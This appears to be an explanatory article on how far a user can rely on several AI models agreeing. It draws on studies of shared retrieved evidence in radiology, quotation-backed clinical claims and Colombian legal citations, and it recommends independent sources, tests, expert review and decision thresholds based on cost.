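Giving several models the same good evidence can improve their answers a great deal, but it also makes them agree more. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 34 models and 169 multiple-choice questions about radiology. Each model answered every question twice, once without help and once with a report that a separate AI system had compiled from a radiology reference collection. All models received the same report for a given question.

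| Measure | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models giving the most common answer (median) | 85% | 97% |
| Entropy of the answers (median) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Share of models that were right (mean) | 74% | 81% |
| Questions that most models got right (high-robustness group) | 50% | 72% |
| Questions that few models got right (low-robustness group) | 9% | 11% |

The entropy values are equivalent to about 1.6 and 1.1 equally common answers. With the report, 33 of the 34 models gave the same answer to the typical question.

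Most of this new agreement was justified. Agreement increased around a right answer on 95 questions and around a wrong one on 11. But the report also slightly increased the share of questions that few models got right, so on some uncertain questions it moved models towards the same wrong answer.

The weakest models benefited most. Gemma-3-4B improved from 51% to 71% and Ministral-8B from 54% to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 85% to 88%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88% to 84%. The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. So someone who already uses a strong model will probably see a smaller gain than the average.

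The experiment compared shared evidence with no evidence, so it cannot show whether separate evidence would have been better for checking. An example shows why it might be. Suppose two models always repeat the conclusion of the report they read, and each report is right on 90% of yes/no questions. If both models read the same report, they always agree and are right 90% of the time. If they read two reports with independent errors, they agree on 82% of questions and are right on about 99% of those.

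Murali and colleagues found some support for this with search agents, since more groups found at least one right answer when their agents started with different queries. A user could apply this by giving one model a clinical guideline and asking another to find a recent review. This works only if the sources are independent, so two websites that copied their figures from the same press release count as one source.

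Giving every model the same source is sensible when the question is whether that source supports a claim. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* had a panel of five language models check facts in summaries of cancer research against the original titles and abstracts. The panel's judgments best matched human experts' judgments when at least four of the five models had to accept a fact. Adding models also reduced the proportion of errors in which the models accepted a claim the experts considered made up. All the models were given the necessary evidence, so they did not have to rely on what they had learned in training.

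Even when a source is genuine, the answer may not follow from it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations rarely contradicted the claims, but they fully supported them in only 33.8% to 79.0% of cases, depending on the model. In some failures, the claim added something the quotation did not contain. Manrique and colleagues found a more basic problem in free-text answers about Colombian law, where only about half of the provisions that models cited were correct. The others were the wrong provision or did not exist.

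Reading the cited passage can expose both faults. The reader should check that the passage contains the exact figure, patient group or legal condition given in the answer, because a passage on the same general topic can seem to confirm more than it does.

### Run a test or a calculation

A test can be stronger evidence than another opinion because its result doesn't depend on which answers models tend to give. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a test passes every right answer and rejects 90% of wrong ones. An answer that passes has a 0.80/(0.80 + 0.02), or 98%, chance of being right. Agreement from an independent model of the same accuracy would raise the chance to 94%, and agreement from a model with an error correlation of 0.6 would raise it to 84%.

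A simple test is enough to show that both agents left out the last post in the fence problem. For a fence 20 metres long, their method gives two posts, but a sketch shows three, one at each end and one in the middle.

Other answers allow similar tests. A programmer can run code on inputs with known outputs, and someone solving an equation can substitute the solution back in. A spreadsheet can add up the items in a budget.

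The test also has to be independent of the answer. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. The user can reduce this risk by writing down a few expected results before seeing the program. Asking a second model to write tests from the original request, without showing it the program, takes the user less work, but both models may misread the request in the same way.

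### When to ask a person

The cost of an error determines how much confidence is enough. Suppose a wrong answer would cost £1,000 and an expert can settle the question for £100. The expert is worth paying if the chance of an error is above 10%. In the two-model example, an answer that independent models agree on has a 6% chance of being wrong, so the user can accept it. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance is 16%, and the user should pay for the expert even though the models agree. If the models disagree, the expert is worth paying in either case.

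Medical and legal errors can easily be more serious than this. In the radiology study, clinical reviewers rated 72% of 572 incorrect outputs as moderately or highly severe, but their ratings of the same errors hardly agreed beyond chance, so the percentage is a poor guide to how dangerous such errors are. An audit in *BMJ Open* found half of chatbots' answers to health questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). Manrique and colleagues conclude that current models need expert supervision for work on Colombian law. In their study, models that scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness, so a non-expert may not be able to tell a wrong answer by how well it addresses the question.

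Experts also make mistakes, and an expert who sees the AI answer first may be influenced by it. The user can instead describe the problem, let the expert reach a view and then show the models' answers. The user can also give the expert facts that the models lacked, such as a patient's full history or the actual contract.

Few people check health claims unless something prompts them to. *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication* (Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,843 participants judged 30 health claims and could look anything up. They did so in only 5.5% of cases, according to Коммерсантъ's *Исследование ВШЭ показало низкую готовность людей проверять медицинские утверждения*. The researchers inferred a search when someone left the page and soon returned, so they would have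 missed searches on another device and counted some unrelated visits to other pages as searches.

Two models may agree on a wrong answer, so a user can decide beforehand when to check what they say. For routine questions, disagreement between the models could be enough reason to check. For a decision about a medicine, a lawsuit or a large payment, the user should check even when the models agree.
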